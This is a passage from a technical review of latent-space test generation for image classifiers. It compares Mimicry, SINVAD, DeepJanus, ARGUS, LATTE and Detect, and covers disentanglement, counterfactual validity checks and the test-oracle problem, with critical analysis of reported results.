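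With so many classes, a small gap is also weaker evidence of a boundary between two of them. Probabilities of 0.06 and 0.02 differ by only 0.04, yet the leading class is three times as likely as the runner-up, and the other classes share 92 per cent of the probability. The classifier may simply have failed to recognise the picture. On MNIST, which has only ten classes and where the classifier is usually confident, a gap of 0.064 more plausibly comes from probabilities of something like 0.53 and 0.47.

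Kang and colleagues also plotted the MNIST classifier's internal activations for the images. For each pair of digits they show, such as 4 and 9, the SINVAD images lie between the clusters of real images of the two digits.

### Mimicry: a separate weight for every layer

Weißl and colleagues wanted finer control than random changes to a single latent vector allow. Mimicry therefore mixes the codes of two images from a class-conditional StyleGAN as follows:

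1. Sample a seed image that the classifier labels correctly, say a 5, and keep its code w₀.
2. Find the class with the second-highest probability, say "6". This is the target.
3. Generate an image of the target class and keep its code, w_g.
4. Create a population of random *mixing strategies*. A strategy contains one weight κ for each layer of the generator.
5. Mix the two codes in every layer, using that layer's weight: w′ = κw₀ + (1 − κ)w_g.
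6. Generate the images, run the classifier on them, score the strategies and breed new ones from the best. Repeat within a budget of 15,000 classifier predictions.

The generators for 32 by 32 images have eight layers, so a strategy is a list of eight numbers. For example, the strategy (1, 1, 1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 1) keeps the 5's overall shape and takes 60 per cent of the middle layers' code from the 6. Original *style mixing* swaps whole layers, so it uses only the weights 0 and 1. That allows only 256 combinations for a given pair of images, probably too few to hit a boundary exactly. Continuous weights let the search approach the boundary in small steps.

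The classifier's second choice suggests a nearby boundary and takes little computation to find. If the classifier gives an image of a 5 some probability of being a 6, the two classes probably meet somewhere near that image. Mimicry also lets the target change during the search, in case another boundary is easier to reach. Weißl and colleagues call this *dynamic* targeting and call a fixed target *rigid*. A tester who wants to examine the boundary between 5 and 8, whatever the classifier's second choice, would need a rigid target.

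Two objectives guide the search. The *confidence balance* compares the probability p₁ of the original class with the probability p₂ of the target:

$$\frac{|p_1 - p_2|}{p_1 + p_2}$$

Lower scores are better. Probabilities of 0.52 and 0.45 score 0.07, while 0.06 and 0.02, which looked good when judged by the simple gap, score 0.5. Weißl and colleagues intend the measure to favour pairs that hold most of the total probability, but the formula doesn't ensure this. If the two classes have probabilities of 0.1 each and a third has 0.8, the score is 0, the best possible.

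The other objective rewards novelty, so that the search doesn't settle on one solution. It favours strategies whose weights are far from those of all earlier ones. Because it compares weights rather than images, strategies can count as different even if their images look alike. For instance, changing the layer that mostly controls colour should make little difference to a grey digit.

The optimiser, AGE-MOEA-2, is an evolutionary algorithm for problems with several objectives. It doesn't need to combine them into one score, so it can keep both strategies that balance the confidences well and more unusual ones. With the novelty objective, the final weights tended towards 0 or 1, so the mixtures resembled ordinary layer swapping. When Weißl and colleagues removed this objective in a test on CIFAR-10, the search used intermediate weights more evenly. This makes sense because the strategies farthest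 apart have weights that are all 0 or 1. The novelty objective therefore works partly against the fine mixing that distinguishes Mimicry.

### Mimicry against SINVAD and DeepJanus

Weißl and colleagues compared the three tools on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and ten ImageNet classes. DeepJanus redraws digits and other simple images from curves, so it could run only on the first three datasets. The system under test was always a WideResNet-50-2, a large image classifier. Each tool searched for ten boundary images per class and could use up to 15,000 predictions for each.

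*Boundary distance* is the distance between the classifier's output and a perfect tie, in which two classes each have probability 0.5 and all others have 0. An output of 0.52, 0.45 and 0.03 is 0.06 from the tie, while complete certainty in one class is 0.71 away. The measure also penalises probability on a third class. By this measure, Mimicry's images were closer to the boundary on all five datasets, although its lead over SINVAD on MNIST could be due to chance (p = 0.28).

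The *escape ratio* is the share of final images for which the original class is no longer among the classifier's top two. A lower ratio is better, because these images give no information about the original class's boundary. The escape ratio is unrelated to Kang and colleagues' class-escape rate. The table also gives the average running time for 15,000 iterations.

| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
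|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escape ratio, Mimicry | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.07 |
| Escape ratio, SINVAD | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| Escape ratio, DeepJanus | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.28 | – | – |
| Seconds, Mimicry | 79 | 77 | 78 | 81 | 413 |
| Seconds, SINVAD | 3.3 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 7.8 |
| Seconds, DeepJanus | 3.9 | 7.9 | 105 | – | – |

On ImageNet, well over half of SINVAD's images had drifted from the original class, compared with 7 per cent of Mimicry's. But SINVAD runs 16 to 53 times faster. Mimicry takes about two hours to generate 100 boundary images on MNIST and more than eleven hours on ImageNet.

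SINVAD also left most of its prediction budget unused on the harder datasets. It reduces its mutation size when progress stalls and eventually stops, and on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet it stopped as early as its settings allowed. Restarting it with the remaining predictions might have improved its results. The tools differ in both generator and search method. SINVAD used a VAE, which tends to blur complex images, and Weißl and colleagues didn't try its search on a StyleGAN or compare separate layer weights with a single shared weight. Their results support Mimicry as a whole but don't show how much the layer weights contribute.

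Mimicry did less well at reaching many different target classes. It covered clearly more targets than SINVAD on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and than DeepJanus on SVHN, but both other tools covered more on MNIST. Weißl and colleagues point out that covering more targets isn't always better, because some pairs of digits, such as 7 and 8, may have no meaningful boundary between them.

### What people saw in the boundary images

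About 20 people per dataset looked at ten images from each tool and ticked every class they recognised, if any. The columns give the average share of ratings that included the original class, the share that included the target class, and the share that included any class.

| Dataset and tool | Original class | Target class | Any class (validity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Mimicry | 0.460 | 0.422 | 0.965 |
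| MNIST, SINVAD | 0.360 | 0.268 | 0.790 |
| MNIST, DeepJanus | 0.690 | 0.090 | 0.830 |
| Fashion-MNIST, Mimicry | 0.417 | 0.280 | 0.944 |
| Fashion-MNIST, SINVAD | 0.272 | 0.210 | 0.757 |
| Fashion-MNIST, DeepJanus | 0.266 | 0.207 | 0.816 |
| SVHN, Mimicry | 0.240 | 0.325 | 0.865 |
| SVHN, SINVAD | 0.134 | 0.233 | 0.673 |
| SVHN, DeepJanus | 0.328 | 0.078 | 0.790 |
| CIFAR-10, Mimicry | 0.470 | 0.089 | 0.803 |
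| CIFAR-10, SINVAD | 0.255 | 0.120 | 0.589 |
| ImageNet, Mimicry | 0.188 | 0.064 | 0.711 |
| ImageNet, SINVAD | 0.243 | 0.064 | 0.707 |

Mimicry has the highest validity on every dataset, though on ImageNet its lead over SINVAD is negligible. On MNIST, people recognised the original digit about as often as the target. This is a success if the aim is to produce images between two classes, but it is less useful for finding faults, because it is reasonable for a classifier to be uncertain about images that people disagree on. DeepJanus's digits mostly still looked like the original to people, so a classifier's uncertainty about them is more likely to indicate a real weakness. These results are averages, however, so Mimicry's figures could come from ten ambiguous digits or from a mixture of clear originals and clear targets.

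People recognised some class in 71 per cent of their ratings of Mimicry's ImageNet images, but the original or the target in at most 25 per cent, so in at least 46 per cent they saw only a class unrelated to the search. Weißl and colleagues suggest that mixing two kinds of object can produce something unfamiliar, whereas SINVAD's blurred photographs keep enough of the original to be recognisable. The choice of classes may also have contributed, because the ten include three sharks, two rays, a cock and a hen, and many people would struggle to tell a tiger shark from a great white. The published ratings don't cover unmodified photographs, so they can't show how often people confuse these animals anyway. With only ten images per tool, the difference between 0.188 and 0.243 is too small to establish that SINVAD preserves labels better.

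### A cheaper search with one weight

In their truncation study, Merabishvili and colleagues replaced Mimicry's optimiser with a simpler method, a binary search over a single weight λ for a chosen set of layers. The method tries the classifier's most likely rival classes in turn until one works. With ten halvings, each rival needs about ten predictions, compared with Mimicry's budget of 15,000.

This saving makes the search less flexible, because a single weight can't keep the shape of one image while blending in part of another's texture unless the tester decides beforehand which layers to mix. Like any binary search, it can also miss boundaries when the answer changes more than once. Merabishvili and colleagues didn't compare it with the full optimiser, so the loss in quality, if any, is unknown.

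### ARGUS: short steps and a retrained generator

A tester can also skip the search for the exact boundary and take a short step from the seed towards another class. *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* introduced this approach in 2025 with a tool called ARGUS. It encodes a seed and a real image of another class, and mixes their latent codes:

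$$z_{\text{new}} = (1-\lambda)\,z_{\text{seed}} + \lambda\,z_{\text{other}}$$

The study used λ = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so the new code always stays closer to the seed. ARGUS's generator, a VQ-VAE, then replaces the mixed code with the nearest entries in a learned *codebook* and decodes the result. The decoder only receives codebook entries, so a mixed code can't give it values it has never processed, although the combination of entries may be new.

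ARGUS also changes the generator's training. One discriminator learns to distinguish mixed latent codes from those of real seeds, and another does the same for the decoded images. The VQ-VAE trains against both, which pushes the mixed images towards the originals. ARGUS uses the discriminators only during training. λ should have the same value in training and in test generation, so a tester who wants a different step size has to repeat the training.

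The experiments used ten seeds per dataset and 30,000 mixtures per seed. The ImageNet experiment covered 50 classes. The table compares ARGUS with ADAPT, which changes pixels using information from inside the classifier and had the highest error rate of the four pixel-based tools in these three cases. The error rate is the share of generated images that the classifier labels differently from the seed's label. SSIM measures structural similarity to the seed and equals 1 for identical images.

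| Dataset and classifier | Error rate, λ = 0.1 | Error rate, λ = 0.3 | Error rate, ADAPT | SSIM, λ = 0.1 | SSIM, λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-4 | 23.5% | 45.6% | 18.8% | 0.987 | 0.864 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 30.3% | 55.1% | 43.8% | 0.925 | 0.645 |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 38.1% | 61.4% | 14.9% | 0.880 | 0.575 |

Longer steps change more answers and produce a greater variety of them. On MNIST, the average number of different labels per seed rose from 3.1 at λ = 0.1 to 7.5 at λ = 0.3. But the images become less like their seeds, especially on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, ADAPT had a higher error rate than ARGUS at λ = 0.1, so the advantage there depends on the longer step.

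Ten people rated the MNIST and CIFAR-10 images for realism compared with the originals, on a scale from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent). ARGUS's images averaged above 3 even at λ = 0.3, while those from the pixel-based tools mostly scored below 2. The raters weren't asked which class they saw, so the error rates may include images whose correct label had changed. The 300,000 results also come from only ten seeds, so a few seeds near a boundary can account for many of them.

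On CIFAR-10 at λ = 0.2, removing the codebook from ARGUS reduced the images' similarity to their seeds from 0.82 to 0.66, and removing the discriminators reduced it to 0.70. The error rate fell from 40 per cent to 32 per cent without the codebook and to 37 per cent without the discriminators, and the variety of wrong answers hardly changed. Interpolation therefore causes most of the errors, while the codebook and discriminators mainly keep the images close to their seeds.

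The study also retrained classifiers with 1,000 ARGUS images added to the training set. On CIFAR-10 with λ = 0.3, this raised accuracy from 85.2 to 88.0 per cent, whereas adding 1,000 real images from the test set raised it only to 85.7 per cent. The improvement makes it less likely that most of the generated images were meaningless, but it doesn't confirm their individual labels.

### LATTE: many directions from each seed

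Duan and colleagues followed ARGUS with LATTE in 2026. LATTE moves the seed toward an image of another class, called an *anchor*. It divides the line between them into ten steps and by default stops after the third, much like ARGUS with λ = 0.3. To choose an anchor, it picks another class at random and then an image from that class. Repeating this moves the seed in many directions.

LATTE's VQ-VAE trains without the two discriminators, so the tester can change the step size without retraining it. Duan and colleagues found that changed answers began to level off after the third or fourth step, while the images kept moving away from their seeds. Beyond the fifth step, the images increasingly resembled the anchor.

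LATTE outperforms Mimicry and SINVAD on photographs as well as on MNIST. *Drift* in the table is a distance between seed and test, computed from features of DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network.

| | LATTE | Mimicry | SINVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed answers, CIFAR-10 (VGG16) | 5,513 | 4,287 | 684 |
| Changed answers, ImageNet (VGG19) | 6,137 | 5,614 | 942 |
| Seconds per 10,000 images, CIFAR-10 | 9.6 | 41.8 | 13.5 |
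| Seconds per 10,000 images, ImageNet | 53.7 | 214.3 | 68.4 |
| Average drift, CIFAR-10 | 0.103 | 0.142 | 0.124 |
| Average drift, ImageNet | 0.066 | 0.114 | 0.093 |

The counts are hard to interpret. Duan and colleagues give the budget both as 10,000 images per seed and as 10,000 in total, so the share of tests that changed an answer is unclear. For the MNIST classifier LeNet-5, they report 2,875 changed answers in the main comparison but more than 4,300 in a later experiment with the same step size.

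The comparison with Mimicry also seems to count something other than finished boundary images. In Weißl and colleagues' study, one finished MNIST image took up to 79 seconds, so 10,000 could take about nine days at that rate. Duan and colleagues report 38 seconds for 10,000, which is close to the time Mimicry takes for that many single evaluations. This suggests that they counted the images tried during the search. Mimicry also isn't designed to change the model's answer, since its confidence balance gives the same score to an image just before the boundary as to one just beyond it.

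LATTE's low drift means that its images stay close to their seeds, as measured by DINOv2's features, but a small change can turn a 4 into a 9. No people rated the images, so Duan and colleagues treat a changed answer as a sign of instability rather than a definite error.

On 10,000 generated images per dataset, LATTE caused more disagreements between two classifiers than CIT4DNN did: 2,756 against 718 on MNIST, and 4,991 against 2,463 on SVHN. Given their accuracy, the two MNIST classifiers can disagree on at most 2.3 per cent of the real test images, but they disagreed on 27.6 per cent of LATTE's. This large increase shows that steps towards other classes reach the region where classifiers differ, though some of these images may be ambiguous, as with CIT4DNN.

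Neither ARGUS nor LATTE uses the classifier to decide where an individual test lies in the latent space, so a developer can run the same images on every new version of a network. Mimicry's images lie near the decision boundary of one particular classifier, and that boundary may move when the classifier is retrained.

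## Tracing failures to visible features

When a test mixes two faces, many features change at once, so if the classifier gives a wrong answer, the cause could be the hair, lighting, age or expression. If a pair of glasses is the only visible change, the tester can report that the classifier fails when glasses are added. A developer can then collect more photographs of people with glasses and estimate how often the failure will occur in use, neither of which is possible with only a single odd image.

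Tracing a failure to a visible feature requires a *disentangled* latent space, in which separate coordinates control separate visible features. Most work on feature-level testing uses style-based GANs, whose latent spaces are more disentangled than those of ordinary VAEs.

### One channel at a time

*Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) presents a tool called Detect. Mimicry mixes the codes w, but Detect works one step further into the generator. In each layer, a learned transformation turns w into numbers called *channels*, which set the strength of that layer's features. The face generator has 9,088 channels. Chen and colleagues chose channels because their disentanglement score is 0.75, compared with 0.54 for w.

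For a classifier that detects eyeglasses, the tool works as follows:

1. Generate a random face and record the classifier's *logit*, its raw score before conversion to a probability.
2. Use gradients to estimate how strongly each channel affects the logit. Keep the 15 most sensitive channels in each early or middle layer and the top five in each fine layer.
3. Change one channel by a fixed amount in the direction that lowers the classifier's confidence. If the logit falls by more than 40 per cent, call the channel *influential*.
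4. Give a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, the original face, the changed face and a map of the differences. It has to answer whether glasses were added or removed. A majority vote over several faces labels the channel as relevant or irrelevant to the task.
5. For relevant channels, adjust the size of the change until the image lies at the decision boundary, then have the vision-language model label the new image.

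Computing the gradients takes about six seconds per face. Without access to them, a tester can nudge each of the 9,088 channels in turn, but this takes 140 seconds and finds channels with much weaker effects.

In the glasses example, one channel removes the glasses from a face, and the classifier correctly changes its answer to "no glasses". On another face, the glasses change but remain visible, and the classifier wrongly stops detecting them. Other channels alter the eyebrows, the expression or the sunlight. These changes should make no difference, but they lower the classifier's confidence on the first face and change its answer on the second. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a *shortcut*, in which the classifier relies on something that tends to accompany glasses in the training data.

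A drop in confidence is weaker evidence than a wrong answer. If a logit falls from 5 to 2.9, Detect records a shortcut because the drop is 42 per cent. But the probability falls only from 99.3 to 94.8 per cent, which no user would notice. The published prompt is also limited to glasses, so a "no" shows that something else changed, but not that only one thing did.

### What Detect found

Chen and colleagues tested classifiers for glasses and gender on CelebA, a classifier for 78 dog breeds, and a car detector. They also ran a simplified version, Detect*, which skips the relevance check and accepts any single channel that changes the answer. They used only Detect* for dogs and cars, because general vision-language models can't reliably judge fine differences between breeds, and the car generator makes only cars. The table compares averages over 50 seeds. Similarity is between the original and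 the changed image, and boundary distances are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Seconds, Detect* | Seconds, Mimicry | Similarity, Detect* | Similarity, Mimicry | Boundary distance, Detect* | Boundary distance, Mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 1.3 | 96.8 | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 3.00 |
| Gender | 3.8 | 96.3 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 1.87 |
| Cars | 3.2 | 51.0 | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
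| Dogs | 3.7 | 12.3 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.42 |

Detect*'s higher similarity is partly built in, since it changes one channel while Mimicry blends in another image. The boundary distances are more informative. A single channel is enough to reach the boundary for glasses, but Mimicry gets closer for cars. With the relevance check on, Detect's distance for gender rises to 2.44, worse than Mimicry's. Chen and colleagues suggest that gender depends on changes all over the face. If so, failures that need several features at once are hard to find by changing one channel at a time.

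Two glasses classifiers had nearly the same accuracy on test images, 99.70 per cent for ResNet50, a convolutional network, and 99.17 per cent for SWAG, a transformer with a frozen pretrained core. But changes to the glasses made up 79 per cent of the influential changes that the analysis kept for ResNet50 (329 of 415), and only 33 per cent for SWAG (55 of 168). SWAG's leading shortcuts were face width, contour and lighting, while ResNet50's included frame style, eyebrow height and clothing. Chen and colleagues had picked SWAG for its reported robustness to such features.

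Test accuracy alone would not have revealed this difference, but the size of the difference is uncertain. The analysis kept only channels that mattered for more than one image, which removed 356 of SWAG's 524 influential changes and 133 of ResNet50's 548. The channel counts add to the uncertainty. SWAG has 39 relevant and 56 irrelevant channels, but only 60 were selected, so at least 35 seem to count as both. A channel that alters the glasses on some faces and something else on others does not correspond to a single feature.

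The other baseline, SpRAy, groups heat maps of the pixels that influenced each answer. Most of its maps highlighted the area around the eyes, which includes both glasses and eyebrows, so they can't distinguish the influence of one from the other. Changing one feature while keeping the other the same can.

Chen and colleagues also retrained ResNet50's last layer on a mixture of real and generated faces. Accuracy on held-out generated boundary images rose from 93.5 to 100 per cent, and accuracy on real faces stayed at 99.7 per cent. The same generator produced the held-out images and the same vision-language model labelled them, so the gain may not carry over to difficult real photographs.

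### Perturbing the generator at different depths

An earlier method changes what happens inside the generator without picking out single features. Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, treat the generator as a chain of layers and add a perturbation pᵢ to the output of each:

$$g_i'(a) = g_i(a) + p_i$$

The search uses gradients from the classifier to adjust all the perturbations together until the classifier outputs a randomly chosen wrong class. A limit on their total size starts low and rises gradually, so the search tends to find small changes. As in a style-based GAN, early layers control coarse features and late layers control fine ones. The classifier labelled one image of a volcano "goldfish" after the sky darkened, lava erupted, a rocky outcrop appeared and the texture of the trees shifted.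 Nobody could tell which of these changes caused the failure.

The depth of the perturbation is informative. The table gives the average perturbation size needed to produce the wrong class on ImageNet, so a higher number means a more robust classifier. Two of the classifiers had been trained to resist small pixel changes.

| Classifier | First six layers (coarse) | Middle six | Last six (fine) |
|---|---|---|---|
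| ResNet50, ordinary | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 |
| EfficientNet-B4, ordinary | 97 | 22 | 24 |
| ResNet50, pixel-robust (Engstrom) | 33 | 21 | 141 |
| ResNet50, pixel-robust ("Fast") | 29 | 22 | 102 |

Pixel training made ResNet50 far harder to mislead with fine changes but about three times easier to mislead with coarse ones. Dunn and colleagues suggest that a network trained to ignore texture has to rely more on coarse features, some of which are unreliable too. The pixel-robust networks are also less accurate on ordinary ImageNet images, at 55 to 58 per cent against 76 per cent for the standard ResNet50, which may partly explain their weakness.

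### Planted faults and "undetectable" ones

In their 2021 paper, Dunn and colleagues planted shortcuts to test whether the method would reveal them. They retrained networks on a few hundred images in which, for example, every building under a clear sky was labelled "palace" and every building under clouds "castle". They then perturbed the first six of the generator's 18 layers to turn one class into the other, made 200 tests per network, and judged by eye whether the planted feature had changed in the direction that would reveal the shortcut.

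| Planted shortcut | Tests revealing it, starting from the first class | Starting from the second |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf in snow, husky on grass | 68% | 36% |
| Palace under clear sky, castle under clouds | 67% | 73% |
| Screen switched on, monitor switched off | 48% | 32% |
| Screwdriver sloping down, ballpoint pen sloping up | 21% | 9% |
| Coffee mug with handle on right, cup with handle on left | 15% | 16% |
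| Alp in strong colours, volcano in dull ones | 94% | 88% |
| German shepherd with tongue in, golden retriever with tongue out | 25% | 34% |
| Orange with leaves, lemon without | 69% | 11% |

These are good results, given that the search had no information about the planted feature, but they depend on what the generator can do. It readily removes leaves from oranges but rarely adds them to lemons, probably because it rarely generates lemons with leaves. A low percentage can also mean that the network learned a shortcut other than the intended one. There is no control count for a network without the fault, where clouds might also appear over some palaces when the search pushes towards "castle".

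The method produced at least 200 failures for each pair of classes on an ordinary EfficientNet, but nameable features like clouds or leaves didn't explain them. Dunn and colleagues argue that this is to be expected, because nothing in training favors the features people use. A real failure therefore can't always be described in terms of such features.

The claim of "previously undetectable faults" in their title rests on two experiments. In the first, they measured how far 1,000 tests had moved from their seeds, pixel by pixel. Every test lay well beyond the limits that pixel-based methods normally use, so those methods could not have generated it. Different images might still expose the same fault, so in the second experiment they took pixel tests and latent tests built to mislead EfficientNet and ran them on the two pixel-robust networks. These networks classified 56 and 53 per cent of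 the pixel tests correctly, close to their accuracy on ordinary images, but only 27 and 24 per cent of the latent tests.

Training against pixel changes thus fixes failures on pixel tests but leaves many of the failures on latent tests. The gap is smaller for tests built to mislead an ordinary ResNet50, at 36 and 32 per cent against 25 and 22. Some of the errors on latent tests may also come from images whose correct label had changed, or from generated seeds that the robust networks would have misclassified anyway. "Undetectable" here means undetectable by pixel methods and fixed filters such as artificial fog. Earlier searches over a GAN's inputs could also make large visible changes.

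### Scoring features after the search

A tester can also let many features change and measure them afterwards. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025) starts from a real image and moves its latent vector along the classifier's gradient until the classifier's score reaches a chosen target. The result is a *counterfactual*, an image that shows what would have had to be different for the classifier to give another answer. In an MNIST example, the classifier had labelled a 6 as a 0, and its label changed to 6 as the digit's upper stroke grew longer.

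For faces, they trained a simple predictor for each labelled attribute in CelebA, such as lipstick or glasses. The score of attribute a is

$$\phi_a = \frac{g_a(x') - g_a(x)}{\text{range of } a}$$

where g_a is the predictor, x the original and x′ the counterfactual. If the predicted probability of lipstick falls from 0.9 to 0.2, lipstick scores −0.7. Averaging 100 faces, with the sign reversed where the search lowered the classifier's score, gives a summary of the whole classifier. Make-up, lipstick and arched eyebrows led the list for youth, attractiveness and femininity.

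These scores measure what changed, which may not be what the classifier responded to. If lipstick and eyebrows both change but only the eyebrows affect the classifier, both still receive a high score. A feature without a label receives no score. CelebA has no label for hair length, so when the search shortened a person's hair, the change didn't appear in the scores. Goldwasser and Hooker consider "wavy hair" the closest label that does appear, so a developer who relied only on the scores would collect photographs of the wrong hairstyles.

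### Features that move together

The hair example illustrates a general difficulty. A generator may store features together if they occur together in its training data. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) explains why, using height and foot length. Tall people mostly have long feet, so a model with an independent coordinate for each feature would generate many tall people with tiny feet, who are rare in the data. A model fits the data better with one coordinate for overall size and another for departures from the usual proportions. The paper proves that, under smoothness conditions, a model with independent coordinates can match such data perfectly only if its coordinates mix the features.

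They trained 4,260 models, mostly on artificial images with planted correlations. In one set, object size was correlated with viewing angle. The entanglement score for this pair was 0.38 under the strongest correlation and 0.08 with no correlation, while other pairs stayed at about 0.09. Standard disentanglement scores, computed over all features, did not reveal the problem. Detect's overall score of 0.75 therefore doesn't rule out that glasses share a channel with another feature, such as age.

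Labels help separate correlated features. Träuble and colleagues used 100 labelled images to reduce the score from 0.38 to 0.17. Training on pairs of images that differ in one feature often separated the features completely. But labels don't remove the conflict if the method still requires independent codes. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) shows that codes for correlated features cannot be independent even with full supervision, and instead makes them independent conditional on the correlated attributes.

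The proof concerns models with independent coordinates. A style-based GAN's codes w don't have that restriction, but they can still mix features. In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) looked for a direction in StyleGAN2's codes that controls hair length. Moving along it to shorten the hair also made faces look more masculine, so a tester of a gender classifier would have blamed the hair for errors that the face shape may have caused. Balakrishnan and colleagues removed from each direction its components along the directions of other attributes. This eliminated the unwanted change, but the method works only for attributes that someone has thought to measure.

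Controlling for correlated features can change conclusions about real systems. On photographs of members of parliament, gender classifiers made the most errors on dark-skinned women. Hardly any light-skinned women in that collection have short hair, so the effects of skin colour and hair length are hard to separate. Using generated faces that varied skin, hair and gender separately, Balakrishnan and colleagues found more errors on women with shorter hair and no consistent effect of skin colour.

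### Images that the generator cannot reproduce

Reconstructing a real photograph can alter visible features. In three examples from Goldwasser and Hooker, reconstruction changed one face's profile, another's eyes and a third's hair. If the classifier's answer then changes after an edit, the edit may not be the cause. Suppose the logit for "glasses" is 4 on the photograph, 1 on the unedited reconstruction and −0.5 after the eyebrows are edited. Reconstruction accounts for 3 points of the 4.5-point drop. Comparing the edited image with the reconstruction avoids this error, but the finding then applies to the generated face, not the person in the photograph.

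Sampled seeds avoid the problem, which is one advantage of Detect. But they can't explain a failure on a particular real image.

### Class information in the style code

Some methods go further and assume that a whole block of the latent code never affects the label. In *adversarial mixing*, Gowal and colleagues changed only the fine layers. They searched for fine codes that made the classifier fail, then trained it on the resulting images with the original labels. This raised a smile detector's accuracy from 90.2 to 92.3 per cent, while training with random fine codes raised it only to 90.4.

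The search was most useful for rare variations. Gowal and colleagues coloured MNIST digits red, green or blue and trained a generator on a set that was 99.9 per cent red. On digits split evenly among the colours, a simple classifier reached 85.0 per cent accuracy with adversarial mixing and 53.6 per cent with random mixing. When the generator's training colours were balanced, random mixing did slightly better, at 88.6 per cent against 85.1 per cent for adversarial mixing. Gowal and colleagues concede that a tester rarely knows which variations leave the label unchanged.

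Bach, Nguyen Hong and Do (2026), in *Marginal Matching Does Not License Factorized Sampling*, examine autoencoders that split the code into *content*, which should determine the class, and *style*, which shouldn't. Training usually pushes the overall distribution of style codes towards a bell curve. A good match is not evidence that style is free of class information, though many users treat it as such. Suppose the style code is one number, positive for images of a 1 and negative for images of a 7. With equally many of each digit, the numbers can follow a perfect bell curve even though the sign reveals the class.

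Bach and colleagues measured this leakage with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that predicts the digit from the style code alone. On their main model, the probe was right 100 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent by chance. Across six variations of the model's design, its lowest accuracy was 92.6 per cent on MNIST and 44.0 per cent on CIFAR-10. For four standard autoencoders, its accuracy on MNIST was between 73.9 and 93.0 per cent. This is less surprising because those models have no separate content code, so their latent vectors have to encode the digit.

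A probe can succeed on information that the decoder doesn't use. In the coloured digits, for example, colour may predict the digit without affecting its shape. Bach and colleagues therefore combined the content code of one digit with the style code of another. An independent classifier assigned 96.5 per cent of the resulting images to the class of the digit that supplied the style. A tester who changed only the "style" of a 4 would often get a 9 or a 7, and would mistake the classifier's correct answer for a failure.

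Four remedies lowered the probe's accuracy to between 21 and 46 per cent, still well above chance. The audit covered autoencoders, so it doesn't show how much class information the fine layers of a style-based GAN carry. The same two tests, probing and swapping, would measure that in any generator.

### Checks that would support a causal reading

To claim that adding glasses causes a failure, the tester has to show that the edit adds glasses, that nothing else relevant changes, and that the classifier responds to the glasses. *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (2023) turns part of this into measurements:

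- *Composition*: an edit that changes nothing should return the original image. Repeating it makes the generator's own distortions easier to see.
- *Effectiveness*: after an edit that adds glasses, a separate classifier or program should detect glasses.
- *Reversibility*: adding the glasses and taking them off again should restore the original.

*Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) adds that making several edits one by one should give the same result as making them all at once. But high scores aren't enough. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out that a model that always returns the original image scores perfectly on composition and reversibility. The separate classifier may also have learned the same correlations as the generator, in which case it could accept an older face as evidence of glasses.

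Human raters are a safer check, and *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2019) recommends them for separating a classifier's bias from bias in the generator or in the attribute labels. Balakrishnan and colleagues had five people rate every generated face on each of eight attributes, and used these ratings instead of the values the generator was meant to produce. The 520,000 ratings took about ten hours and cost about $6,200, at 1.2 cents each.

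With such ratings, a regression can estimate the effect of glasses while holding the other rated features constant. Balakrishnan and colleagues say that this requires the regression to fit the relationship reasonably well, include every relevant feature, and leave out features that the edit itself influences. They suspect that theirs omitted a relevant feature, because some of their generated faces had gained earrings, which nobody had rated.

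Real photographs provide a further check. *Matched sample selection with GANs for mitigating attribute confounding* (2021) projects real faces into a GAN's latent space and pairs those that lie close together but differ in the attribute under study. If the classifier also fails more often on the face with glasses in each pair, the fault is unlikely to be an artefact of generated images. Inaccurate projections can produce poor matches, so someone still has to inspect the paired photographs.

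## Deciding the correct answer for a generated input

A tester can blame a classifier's failure on a pair of glasses in the image only if the classifier's answer was wrong, and a newly generated image doesn't come with the correct answer. A few lines of code can confirm that each number in a sorting program's output is at least as large as the one before, but checking a digit classifier's answer requires reading the digit, which is the classifier's own task. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes this as the *oracle problem*: many systems have no test oracle that is easy to run, and the only way to judge an answer is to do the system's work again.

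*GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth* (2025) considers it infeasible to label automatically generated images by hand because there are too many. It discusses substitutes such as estimates of the tested network's uncertainty. These can help testers choose which images to check first, but they miss mistakes made with low uncertainty. Most testers instead take the expected answer from the seed, the requested class, a second network or a small group of people.

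### Labels from the seed or the request

Reusing the seed's label requires no new labelling, but the label becomes wrong if the search changes the input's class. This causes false alarms and also hides real mistakes. For example, if a 4 turns into a clear 9 and the classifier still predicts "4", the tester records a pass.

In LATTE, Duan and colleagues compare the classifier's answer on the edited image with its answer on the seed, so they don't need a label. But if the classifier misclassifies the seed and then classifies the edited image correctly, the correct answer would also count as a failure.

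The class requested from a conditional generator can be the right label for nearly every generated input and still mislead the tester. In Byun and colleagues' random sampling on MNIST, only about one generated image in 900 was a false alarm, but false alarms made up a third of the apparent failures because the classifier's own mistakes were almost as rare.

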